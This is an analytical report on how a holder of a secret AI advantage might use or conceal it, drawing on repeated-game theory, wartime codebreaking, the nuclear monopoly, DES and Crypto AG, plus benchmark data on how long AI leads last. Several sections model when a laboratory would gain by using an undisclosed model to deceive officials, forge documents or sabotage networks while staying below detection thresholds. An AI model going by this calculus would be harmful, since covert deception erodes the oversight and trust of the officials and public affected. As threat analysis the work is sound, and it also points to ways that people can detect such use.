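The informed player can instead ignore the information and toss a coin between top and bottom in every round. The opponent then learns nothing, and the informed player earns 1/4 per round. If both players know which round is the last, the informed player does better still by using the information only in that round, when the opponent has no time to respond. Over ten rounds, the informed player earns 0.5 in total by fully using the information immediately, 2.5 by ignoring it, and 2.75 by waiting for the last round.

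This is compatible with the advice that a short lead favours early use, because Aumann and Maschler assume that the secret lasts until the last round, while Axelrod and Iliev assume that the advantage can disappear earlier. A holder therefore has reason to wait if it is sure its lead will last six months, but not if it fears a rival's announcement next week.

Reversing the signs makes openness the best policy. If the informed player *loses* 1 at top-left in A and at bottom-right in B, it can avoid every loss by picking bottom in A and top in B. The opponent learns the version in the first round but cannot exploit it. A player who ignored the information would lose 1/4 per round for no benefit. A holder is in a similar position if it learns from its model that one of two reactor designs is unsafe. It can openly choose the other design, because rivals who notice cannot make that design dangerous.

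An informed player sometimes does best by revealing only part of the secret. In another of Aumann and Maschler's examples, the informed player earns nothing in the long run by either revealing the secret fully or concealing it completely. The player can earn 1 per round by randomly choosing a row at the start, with a 75 percent chance of choosing the one that fits the true version of the game, and then playing that row every round. The opponent becomes 75 percent sure which version is true, which is not enough certainty to exploit the information fully.

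A single theorem covers all these examples. Let *p* be the probability the opponent gives to version A, and let *u*(*p*) be the most the informed player can guarantee per round while ignoring the information. If you plot *u* for every *p* from 0 to 1 and stretch a string tightly over the top, the string traces the *concavification* of *u*, the lowest curve that is nowhere below *u* and never sags. Aumann and Maschler proved that the most the informed player can guarantee per round in the long run is the height of the string at the starting value of *p*.

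In the first example, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). This curve is an arch, so the string lies on it everywhere and concealment is best. With the signs reversed, the curve sags and the string runs straight across at zero. The string touches the curve only at the ends, where the opponent knows the version for certain, so the informed player does best by revealing everything. The informed player cannot do better than the string because the opponent's belief eventually settles. After that, the informed player's choices hardly depend on the secret, so it no longer gives them an extra advantage.

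The theorem is about games without an end, but there is also a limit for shorter ones. Over *n* rounds, the average gain can be higher than the long-run value by at most

*M* × (the sum of √(*p*(1 − *p*)) over the versions) / √*n*,

where *M* is the size of the largest payoff and *p* is now each version's starting probability. In the first example this comes to 1/√*n*. Over 100 rounds the informed player can average at most 0.35 instead of 0.25, and over 10,000 rounds at most 0.26. For very short games the limit is no help. The opponent can always hold the informed player to 1/2 per round by choosing at random, and the formula gives less than 1/2 only after 16 rounds. It therefore places no useful limit on a holder who has time for only a dozen important moves.

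A secret that soon goes out of date is also worth using more freely. In Renault's variant of the first example, the version can change between rounds. If it changes a third of the time, the informed player can average 0.4 per round instead of 0.25, because the player's choice in one round reveals less about the version in the next. A company that trains a new model every few months may be closer to this variant than to the original, since outsiders can infer less about the next model from the exposed one.

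The secret may also be an ability. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, studied contests in which a player's strength is hidden. A stronger player first behaves just as a weaker one would, then switches to full strength. In their simulated chase, the best time to switch was sometimes partway through.

### Reasons to show an advantage

A weapon cannot deter rivals who don't know it exists. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain politically, but its rival may then find a countermeasure. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries and concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it is not unique and when the rival may be unable to counter it.

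Jensen, Atalan and colleagues (2024) used a formal model of a crisis between two states in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They found three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense. If a rival has underestimated a much stronger state, that state can reveal the weapon instead of making a show of force. Between states of similar strength, revealing it can make a rival who is taking reckless risks reconsider. A state whose forces have done badly in another war can reveal it to restore its reputation.

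For the first of these to work, the rival has to notice the new capability and understand what it means. An AI company could easily meet this condition by publishing a proof or inviting officials to a demonstration. The audience might be investors, researchers who are hard to hire, or a government whose favour the company wants. Showing a result also reveals less than showing the method, though rivals learn that the result is possible. The company might gain influence by showing its advantage, a benefit missing from all the calculations about concealment.

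Showing strength can also alarm people. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a game in which one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a weaker state does not know whether the stronger state would use it to violate the weaker state's sovereignty. A demonstration of strength does not resolve this uncertainty, because a peaceful state and an aggressive one could give the same demonstration. If the weaker state cannot tell which kind it faces, it may respond as though the stronger state were aggressive.

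### One model with many uses

An AI model does not become weaker when outsiders learn of it, whereas a browser flaw becomes useless once the browser's maker repairs it. In the threshold rule's terms, many uses of a model have stealth almost equal to persistence, because the model will probably be just as useful next month whether or not anyone notices. Exposure matters when it provokes a response, such as a new law, or when the method works only on people who do not know about it.

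The rule therefore sets a different threshold for different uses of the same model. If the advantage is worth 0.84, as in the worked example, a use that raises the risk of losing it by 50 percentage points has to gain at least 0.42, while one that raises the risk by a single point has to gain only 0.0084. A rational holder would have the model write code and draft memos every day, but would have it forge a document or sabotage a network only when the gain justified the risk. The holder would also be far more willing to argue openly than to deceive, since exposure does much less damage to an honest argument.

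Some uses even make the lead last longer. For example, a company that uses the model to speed up its own AI research is more likely to keep its advantage than one that leaves the model unused. *S* is then larger than *P*, which makes the threshold negative, so the company should use the model even for tasks with no immediate gain. It may therefore grow much stronger before it does anything that outsiders would notice.

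A holder may also be able to use a hidden model at less than full strength. In *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024), spies limit their activity to avoid discovery, and governments tolerate espionage up to a tacitly agreed level. Suppose the holder in the worked example can likewise use the model at any strength from 0 to 100 percent, with gains proportional to the strength and added risk proportional to its square. At stakes of 0.4, a holder that can only choose between full use and none would do nothing, because the threshold is 0.42. A holder that can adjust never waits entirely, and at these stakes it would use the model at about 44 percent strength, which adds about 10 percentage points to the risk instead of the 50 added by full use. If AI influence works like this, outsiders should expect a steady stream of small uses more than one dramatic surprise.

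The holder also decides who else gets the model. Landolt and colleagues note that earlier work on cyber conflict, including Axelrod and Iliev's, treats each side's capabilities as fixed. In their game, an AI developer chooses when attackers and defenders receive its new model. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it. Because the defender has more to do, giving both sides the same better model at once may not help the defender and can even make things worse, but giving defenders early access does help. When Landolt and colleagues set the game's parameters using language models' estimates of what recent AI systems can do, early access was also the developer's best choice, even after accounting for the downside of delaying the public release.

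Axelrod's assumption that the stakes come from outside is doubtful for an AI company, which may be able to create high stakes instead of waiting for them. The laboratory with the licensing bill can decide when to propose an amendment or file a lawsuit, and its model may be good at finding moments when a small action would matter. The laboratory may also misjudge its own position, because it has to estimate both *S* and *P*, and Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes are large.

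### Targets who never compare notes

In Aumann and Maschler's model, the opponent sees and remembers every move and knows which versions of the game are possible. By contrast, a voter who chats with a persuasive AI for ten minutes may not suspect that a stronger model exists, and has no record of what the AI told anyone else. Persuasion is also not always a contest, since a person who changes their mind for good reasons may be better off.

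In the first example, the informed player would face no penalty for using the information if every round brought a new opponent who knew nothing of earlier rounds. The player could then earn 1/2 every time, or 5 over ten rounds, compared with 2.75 for waiting until the last round to use it. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, studied a less extreme case, in which each opponent plays only briefly. Aumann and Maschler's result still holds if these opponents can see all past moves, but the informed player can sometimes earn more if they see them imperfectly.

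The effect also appears when one informed player faces two opponents at once, as in Pahl (2024), *Information spillover in multiple zero-sum games*. The informed player gets the full value of both games if neither opponent can see the other's game. If they can, each learns from how the informed player treats the other, and in some games the informed player can then no longer get the full value. A lobbyist who gives two committee members different reasons for the same vote has this problem if the members talk to each other.

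A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether officials warn one another. Suppose the laboratory uses its model to deceive 100 officials, one after another. As in the first example, each attempt earns 1/2 while nobody suspects anything, and a cautious approach that reveals nothing earns 1/4. If one official notices and warns the others, later attempts earn nothing. With a 1 percent chance of this at each attempt, deception earns about 32 in total, compared with 25 for caution. With a 2 percent chance, deception earns about 22, which is less than caution earns.

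Deceiving more people makes exposure more likely. If the laboratory tries to deceive 1,000 people and the chance of a warning is still 1 percent each time, it earns about 50, while caution would earn 250. Deception becomes the better choice again if the chance falls to one in a thousand. A covert campaign aimed at the public therefore has to be much harder to detect in each conversation than one aimed at a few officials. Journalists and researchers who collect and compare people's conversations with a chatbot can make deception the worse choice even if they catch only a tiny share of it.

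Most of these results assume that the holder acts rationally. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a holder that does nothing remarkable for months has no advantage worth using or is waiting for higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev warned against judging one's vulnerability from what happens when little is at stake. Institutions can respond by limiting how much depends on any single decision. Axelrod made this point about treaties, which can divide a troop withdrawal into stages of similar importance so that neither side ever has a strong reason to break the agreement by surprise. A government could likewise split the laboratory's ten-year contract into one-year awards. Winning the first would be worth much less, and the laboratory's rivals might have caught up by the second.

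## Historical cases of secret technical advantages

Governments and companies have held secret technical advantages before, and a few of these cases are well documented. This section compares four: the Allies' reading of German codes in the Second World War, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, a code-breaking method that IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret, and a Swiss firm that secretly sold rigged cipher machines for the CIA and West German intelligence. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it includes only secrets that eventually came out, because nobody can study an advantage that stayed hidden. The cases can therefore show how long a secret may last and what its holder may gain, but not how often holders succeed.

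### Enigma and the Allied codebreakers

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park learned to read many of these messages, and *Ultra* was the codename for the intelligence from them and from other important enemy ciphers. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), a lecture by the official historian of British wartime intelligence, dates Ultra's first contribution to the spring of 1941. Bletchley had by then been reading some Enigma traffic regularly for a year, but the decrypts had covered only a few German networks, and the British had lacked secure procedures for passing the information to commanders and had little expertise in using it. A lead of only six months would have ended before they gained anything from it.

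Once the British could use Ultra, it made a large difference at sea. In June 1941 Bletchley began reading the German navy's messages almost as quickly as the Germans sent them, and the Admiralty steered convoys away from waiting submarines. Submarines had sunk 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June. In the second half of the year they sank 120,000 tons a month. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. On land, information alone was sometimes not enough. The British had full details of the German plan to attack Crete in May 1941 but still lost the island.

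Acting on a decrypt could reveal the secret. If bombers arrived in a remote part of the sea just as a supply ship was crossing it, the enemy might wonder how they knew. The British therefore sent a search aircraft to "find" the ship first. According to *Enigma · Volume 12*, an unsigned online history, they also flew decoy patrols elsewhere so that their own airmen would not notice that one aircraft always found the enemy. The same history says the Axis believed there were some 400 Allied submarines in the Mediterranean, when there were about 25. The cover flights made each attack less likely to expose Ultra, so the British could use it against ordinary supply ships instead of saving it for major battles.

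German investigators considered whether someone had broken Enigma. Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020) describes how they refused to believe it, even when they could not explain how the British knew their plans. They focused on the cipher's statistics and tested it under artificial conditions, never on real radio traffic, so they missed the weaknesses caused by how operators used the machine.

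Even so, the Germans weakened the advantage without discovering it. Heavy shipping losses led them to send aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean, where they neutralised Malta, the island base for many of the British attacks. According to Hinsley, this had cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts by the end of 1941. Outsiders can respond to the effects of an advantage before they know its cause, so a holder may face an effective response even if the secret is never exposed. The advantage was also interrupted when Bletchley lost access to the Atlantic submarines' messages early in 1942. It did not break their new key until December.

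According to a famous story about Ultra, Winston Churchill knew in advance that the Germans would bomb Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, but let the raid happen to protect the Enigma secret. The raid killed 507 civilians, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). In *Myth*, McIver (2002) traces the claim about Churchill to three books, the first by F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer. *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry* recounts that Winterbotham, writing from memory in 1974, said a decrypt had named Coventry at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid and that he had telephoned the news to Downing Street.

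The evidence against the story is strong. The Week's *History detective* cites codebreakers who said they had failed to break the relevant key that day. Other messages suggested a large raid somewhere, and Churchill had London's defences strengthened. Hinsley found no basis for any claim that Ultra was of value during the Blitz. If the codebreakers were right, Churchill had no specific warning to withhold. Using Ultra with a cover story is better documented as a way of protecting it than leaving it unused.

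Historians also disagree about how much Ultra changed the war. Hinsley rejected the claim that it won the war by itself, because Britain and the Soviet Union survived the worst period with little or no help from it. But he argued that it shortened the war. Without it, he thought, Germany would probably have taken Egypt in 1942 and controlled the Atlantic for longer, and the Allies might have had to postpone the Normandy landings from 1944 to 1946. He admitted that reasoning about a war that never happened is dubious. The Allies kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, about three decades after the war.

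### The American nuclear monopoly

When the United States used the atomic bomb in August 1945, every government learned that such a weapon was possible, and only the methods of making it remained secret. The American monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American planners tried to forecast this date because their decisions about diplomacy, troop deployments and demobilisation depended on it. An AI company that knows it is ahead must similarly guess when its rivals will catch up.

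American officials tried to use their atomic monopoly in diplomacy, especially against the Soviet Union, as the historian Turchetti describes. Secretary of State James Byrnes jokingly threatened to pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, didn't stop stalling. Molotov joked back. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* cites the historian Gregg Herken's view that Molotov was showing the Americans that the threat would not win them political concessions.

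On another reading, the bomb did bring concessions for a few weeks. Gill's *Cold War Origins* sets out the thesis that after Hiroshima American diplomacy became firmer and the Soviet Union more willing to yield. Even on this reading the effect was brief, because talks broke down over Romania and Bulgaria at the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945. The two readings therefore differ more about the first weeks of the monopoly than about the following four years.

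The results may have been poor partly because a threat to use the bomb over a dispute about Romania was hard to believe. The United States could not use a small part of its advantage to gain a small concession, as the holder of a persuasive AI model might be able to. It also failed to turn its lead into permanent rules. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, with inspections and with sanctions for violators. The Soviet Union insisted that existing weapons be destroyed first, as Groff (2019) explains, and the talks reached a stalemate. A country that expects to have its own bomb within a few years also has little reason to accept rules written by the country that already has one.

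The clearest lasting gain was in Japan. *Atomic diplomacy* (2012) attributes American insistence on controlling the occupation partly to the confidence of being the only nuclear power, and partly to Japan's total surrender to American forces. Gill reports that the physicist P. M. S. Blackett and others argued that the bombs secured this surrender before a Soviet invasion could give Moscow a strong claim to influence in the region. Historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. If Blackett was right, an advantage of a few days helped decide who would govern Japan. The American monopoly lasted four years but changed little in eastern Europe, where Soviet troops were already in control.

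### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages between cash machines and its central computer. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. While designing it, IBM's team discovered *differential cryptanalysis*, a powerful way to attack many ciphers. Coppersmith, one of the designers, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew the method well by 1974.

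DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. In each round it mixes parts of the message with parts of a secret key and looks up the results in eight small tables. The mixing operation, written ⊕, compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter every time. Differential cryptanalysis follows the *difference* between two messages instead:

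1. The attacker chooses two messages, *a* and *b*, with a known difference *a* ⊕ *b*, and obtains their encrypted versions.
2. When DES mixes both with the same key bits *k*, the key cancels out, since (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters a table without knowing the key.
3. Some differences are more likely than others to come out of the table. For one input difference in DES, a quarter of all input pairs produce the same output difference, out of sixteen that are conceivable.
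4. The attacker predicts a likely sequence of differences through the rounds, looks for pairs of messages whose final difference fits it, and works out key bits from those pairs.

IBM's team used its knowledge to make DES resistant to the attack. It chose tables in which no output difference has more than a one-in-four chance, and arranged the connections so that a difference spreads to many tables. If a predicted sequence passes through ten affected tables, its chance of being right is at most about one in a million, treating the tables as independent. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir's later attack on the full cipher was impractical because the owner of the key would have had to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, or more than a million gigabytes of text.

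IBM published the whole DES cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, it decided that publishing the reasons would reveal the method and weaken America's advantage over other countries in code-breaking. Outsiders noticed the omission, and many wrongly suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in the cipher. AI companies that found weaknesses in ciphers in 2026 faced a similar choice about what to disclose, since explaining a weakness could help people exploit it.

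The advantage ended after about sixteen years because other people solved the same problem. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break FEAL, a four-round cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Biham and Shamir began their own work. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. Biham and Shamir record in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith did not tell them what IBM had known until shortly before the book went to press.

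The remaining influence was unusual because it benefited people who did not know the secret. Banks had a stronger cipher for years before outsiders could explain why it was strong. The NSA may also have used the method to read other countries' messages, which would have been a good reason to keep it secret, but Coppersmith does not say whether it did. He was defending his own design, though DES's resistance to the published attack supports his explanation.

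### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish inventor, made a fortune from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. By the early 1950s he had designed a much stronger one, and American codebreakers feared losing access to most of the world's secret messages. Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the US government approved. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* dates the agreement to a dinner in Washington in 1951. But according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, American officials rejected the first proposals and Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted them.

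Over the next two decades, the arrangement grew from restricting access to secure machines to include selling rigged ones. In 1967, Hagelin's Swiss company, Crypto AG, released an electronic machine that the NSA had designed. In 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, according to Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. A secure cipher machine produces a long stream of characters that looks random, but the rigged machines' stream repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, which could reduce code-breaking from months to seconds.

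More than 120 countries bought equipment from Crypto AG. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which draws on internal CIA and BND histories, reports that at times, including in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the company's machines. Those who wrote the histories had reason to celebrate the operation, but Dover and Aldrich find the agreement between the two histories persuasive because the Germans wrote theirs partly to correct the American one. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepted the CIA history as authentic, though it found errors in some details about Switzerland.

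The intelligence was useful in negotiations. During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the United States read Egypt's messages to other Arab governments, which helped President Jimmy Carter judge what concessions were possible. During the Iran hostage crisis, the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, could answer about 85 percent of Carter's questions about the thinking in Tehran. Dover and Aldrich caution that it is very hard to trace how intelligence affects a decision, so nobody can say whether the Camp David agreement would have failed without the intercepted messages.

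The operation also raised a better-founded version of the Coventry question. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned* (2020) describes how South American dictatorships that cooperated in repression used the machines. American officials may have learned of planned killings, and Miller asks whether they sometimes failed to intervene in atrocities to protect their access. The CIA and BND histories largely avoid the subject.

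Crypto AG kept most of its customers despite repeated partial exposure. A 1977 biography of an American codebreaker hinted at the arrangement, and a book on the NSA in the early 1980s named the company. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revealed that the United States had read Libyan messages, to justify an air strike. Customers left in large numbers only after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and he later told his story to journalists. By 1996 countries including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts.

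Dover and Aldrich give several reasons why customers stayed with Crypto AG. New machines were expensive, and nobody could guarantee that another supplier's would be safer. Some governments also worried less about the United States than about a neighbour, as Pakistan did about India. When Argentina complained of weak ciphers, the company's engineers supplied supposed fixes that the NSA and BND had approved. In 1977 one engineer actually repaired Syria's machines, and the company dismissed him.

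The owners also worked to keep better products off the market. The NSA let NATO countries make American and British cipher machines without a licence fee, so that European firms would have little reason to design their own. Intelligence officers tried to influence the managers of a Swiss competitor, Gretag, and when that failed, they ran a smear campaign against its products.

But other countries with good codebreakers and computers could exploit the same weaknesses. The Soviet Union, which never bought the machines, read messages that others sent on them. Swiss intelligence learned in 1993 that foreign services owned the company, and began collecting technical details so it could break the weak ciphers too. The BND, fearing full exposure, sold its share to the CIA that year for $17 million, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. By then, strong encryption was widely available and the advantage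 had lost much of its value.

### Why some advantages lasted longer

| | Useful life | What the other side could observe | Where the advantage lay | Who else was working on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | About 4 years, with gaps | Lost ships and failed attacks, which had other possible causes | In a machine the Germans had chosen themselves | German investigators, who trusted the machine |
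| Nuclear monopoly | 4 years | Two destroyed cities | In weapons only the holder had | A Soviet state programme |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Missing design reasons | In knowledge, some of it built into a public standard | A few academic researchers, by the late 1980s |
| Crypto AG | About 25 years before many customers left | Almost nothing | In a product the victims bought from the holder | Customers' experts and competing firms |

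The four cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single feature. The two shortest advantages were the ones whose effects the other side could see, but visibility did not directly end either of them. Germany saw its losses but misidentified the cause, and the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb after it knew that one was possible.

Reading someone's messages leaves no trace in the messages, which made Crypto AG's deception unusually hard to notice. Influence through AI would often be partly visible. A minister who receives an excellent briefing can't easily tell whether a capable adviser or an undisclosed model wrote it. If the minister then makes a surprising decision, opponents may blame an ordinary lobbyist, much as German commanders blamed aircraft and submarines.

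Crypto AG's customers depended on its equipment, which protected the company even after people became suspicious. To switch, customers had to replace the equipment and find another supplier they trusted. A company might have similar protection if a government uses its chatbot or analysis tools every day. Its customers could switch more easily, though, if a rival offered an equally good model through the same kind of software. They could also compare answers from several models, whereas a foreign ministry in 1975 had few independent ways to test a cipher.

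AI companies differ most from Crypto AG in how much competition they face. Several of them already train similar models, hire from the same pool of researchers and know roughly what is possible. In this respect, a leading AI company is more like the United States in 1945, whose rivals had the motive and means to catch up, than IBM in 1974, when few people outside intelligence agencies studied code-breaking. The historical advantages also lasted for years, so their holders had time to learn from early mistakes.

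The lasting effects of these advantages came mostly from particular decisions, such as the terms of Japan's occupation and the design of DES. A temporary monopoly was not enough where the United States needed its rival's continuing consent, as it did for the Baruch Plan.

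## Measurements of how long a lead lasts

In AI, the leads that outsiders can measure last for weeks or months, whereas the Allies read Enigma messages for about four years and IBM kept its code-breaking method secret for about sixteen. Most estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, one point equals a little under four weeks of progress.

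### Gaps between developers

The leading American companies are only weeks apart. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 158.2 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, that puts OpenAI six to eight weeks ahead. The margin of error around each score spans about ten points, so even the order is uncertain. Google took first place in November 2025, lost it to OpenAI three weeks later, regained it in February after ten weeks, and lost it again two weeks later.

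Chinese developers are further behind. Their lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a maximum of 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026. In tests of cyberattack skill, Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months, so it is unclear whether this gap is still shrinking.

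Other comparisons make the gap look almost closed. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. But a small percentage can represent a long time. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored only about 5 percent higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier. Developers can also choose which tests to publish. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

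Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. Many of the best open-weight models now come from China, so this comparison overlaps with the one between countries.

### How to compute a lag

Epoch AI obtained the four-month figure by measuring the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag is the number of days since then. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 points when it came out on 20 April. It beat GPT-5 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had taken first place on 18 November. If catching up means reaching at least the same score, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release.

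Epoch AI's main rule is more lenient. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. A model that scores two points lower may therefore still count, which shortens the lag. If open-weight models had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

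Both rules measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but a lead lasts for the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, which a follower gaining 14 points a year would close in about seven months. A follower gaining 10 points a year would need almost ten months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a different index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure is not an estimate of when an open-weight model will reach that score.

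A lag on benchmarks can also differ from a lag in real use. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, especially for people who constantly bring them new problems. A rival that trails by four months on an index may therefore be further behind as a political adviser, a job that has no standard test.

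### From months to ratios

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times the follower's.

| Lead | Ratio of time horizons | Gap of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 | Leading American companies, spring 2026 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | Open-weight and closed models, 2023 to 2025 |
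| 4 months | 2.2 | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 |
| 14 months | 15 | Chinese and American models, largest since 2023 |

The ratios use the pace of progress in late 2026 for all these gaps, including those from years when progress was slower. At this pace, if the leader's model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 15 hours, a model seven months behind has the same chance on tasks that take a person about four hours.

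The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change would put the ratio for a seven-month lead between about 3.4 and 4.5. The horizons themselves are much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error cancels out of the ratio if it affects all models equally. But if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

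A larger limitation is that most of the tasks are software problems whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks seem closer to political strategy than debugging is.

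Horizons on real work also seem to be shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on benchmarks, and that the difference is growing. According to OpenAI's own figures, its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time rose from just under an hour to a little over two hours, a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, compared with 3.8 at METR's pace. This rough check uses only four data points, too few to be conclusive, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

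Even an exact ratio of horizons would not measure relative power. Suppose a lobbyist needs three hours to draft a brief against the licensing bill. Models with horizons of 4 and 15 hours can both do it more often than not, so the lead adds little. The lead matters more if the plan depends on a ten-hour analysis that the weaker model usually gets wrong, although that model's owner can split the work into smaller parts or have people do some of it. There is also no reason to expect a model with a horizon 3.8 times as long to change 3.8 times as many minds. Task length does not indicate how many listeners are open to an argument, and many may already have made up their minds.

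### What shortens a lead

Imitators can use *distillation*, which means training a model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch, but it requires the stronger model's outputs. A company that sells access to its model therefore also gives imitators training material. Rivals cannot distil an undisclosed model unless someone leaks its outputs.

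An intruder or employee could steal an undisclosed model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. This could reduce one rival's lag to zero in a day. If the holder didn't notice, it would overestimate its lead. DW mentions accusations of intellectual property theft in the rivalry between American and Chinese companies, but these don't establish how many months, if any, theft saved. The published lags reflect any help rivals got from distillation and theft, so rivals working entirely on their own would probably be further behind.

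People who move between companies take knowledge with them. After its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta recruited researchers from its competitors in 2025 to set up a new laboratory. Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level its competitors had passed only two months earlier. Meta also had ample money and chips, so hiring does not explain the whole recovery.

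Published results also help followers, sometimes without any improvement in their models. Firefox's developers publish the code that repairs a flaw some time before users receive the update. An attacker can learn from that code where to look for the flaw, so a weaker model may be enough to exploit it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

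### What lengthens a lead

Computing power can protect a lead even when methods leak, because a rival still needs chips to train and run its own model. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to advance AI, according to DW.

American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. The companies have responded by concentrating on open models built with what DW calls "good enough" technology. Their models have stayed within 14 months of the American ones, but nobody can observe how close they would be without the controls.

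Chip controls may limit how much a rival can use a model more than they limit how good the model is. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users used $23,000 worth. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could not use it on this scale.

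Companies can also withhold information. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment partly to do this, as co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Withholding a model's outputs also prevents distillation, but loses the company sales.

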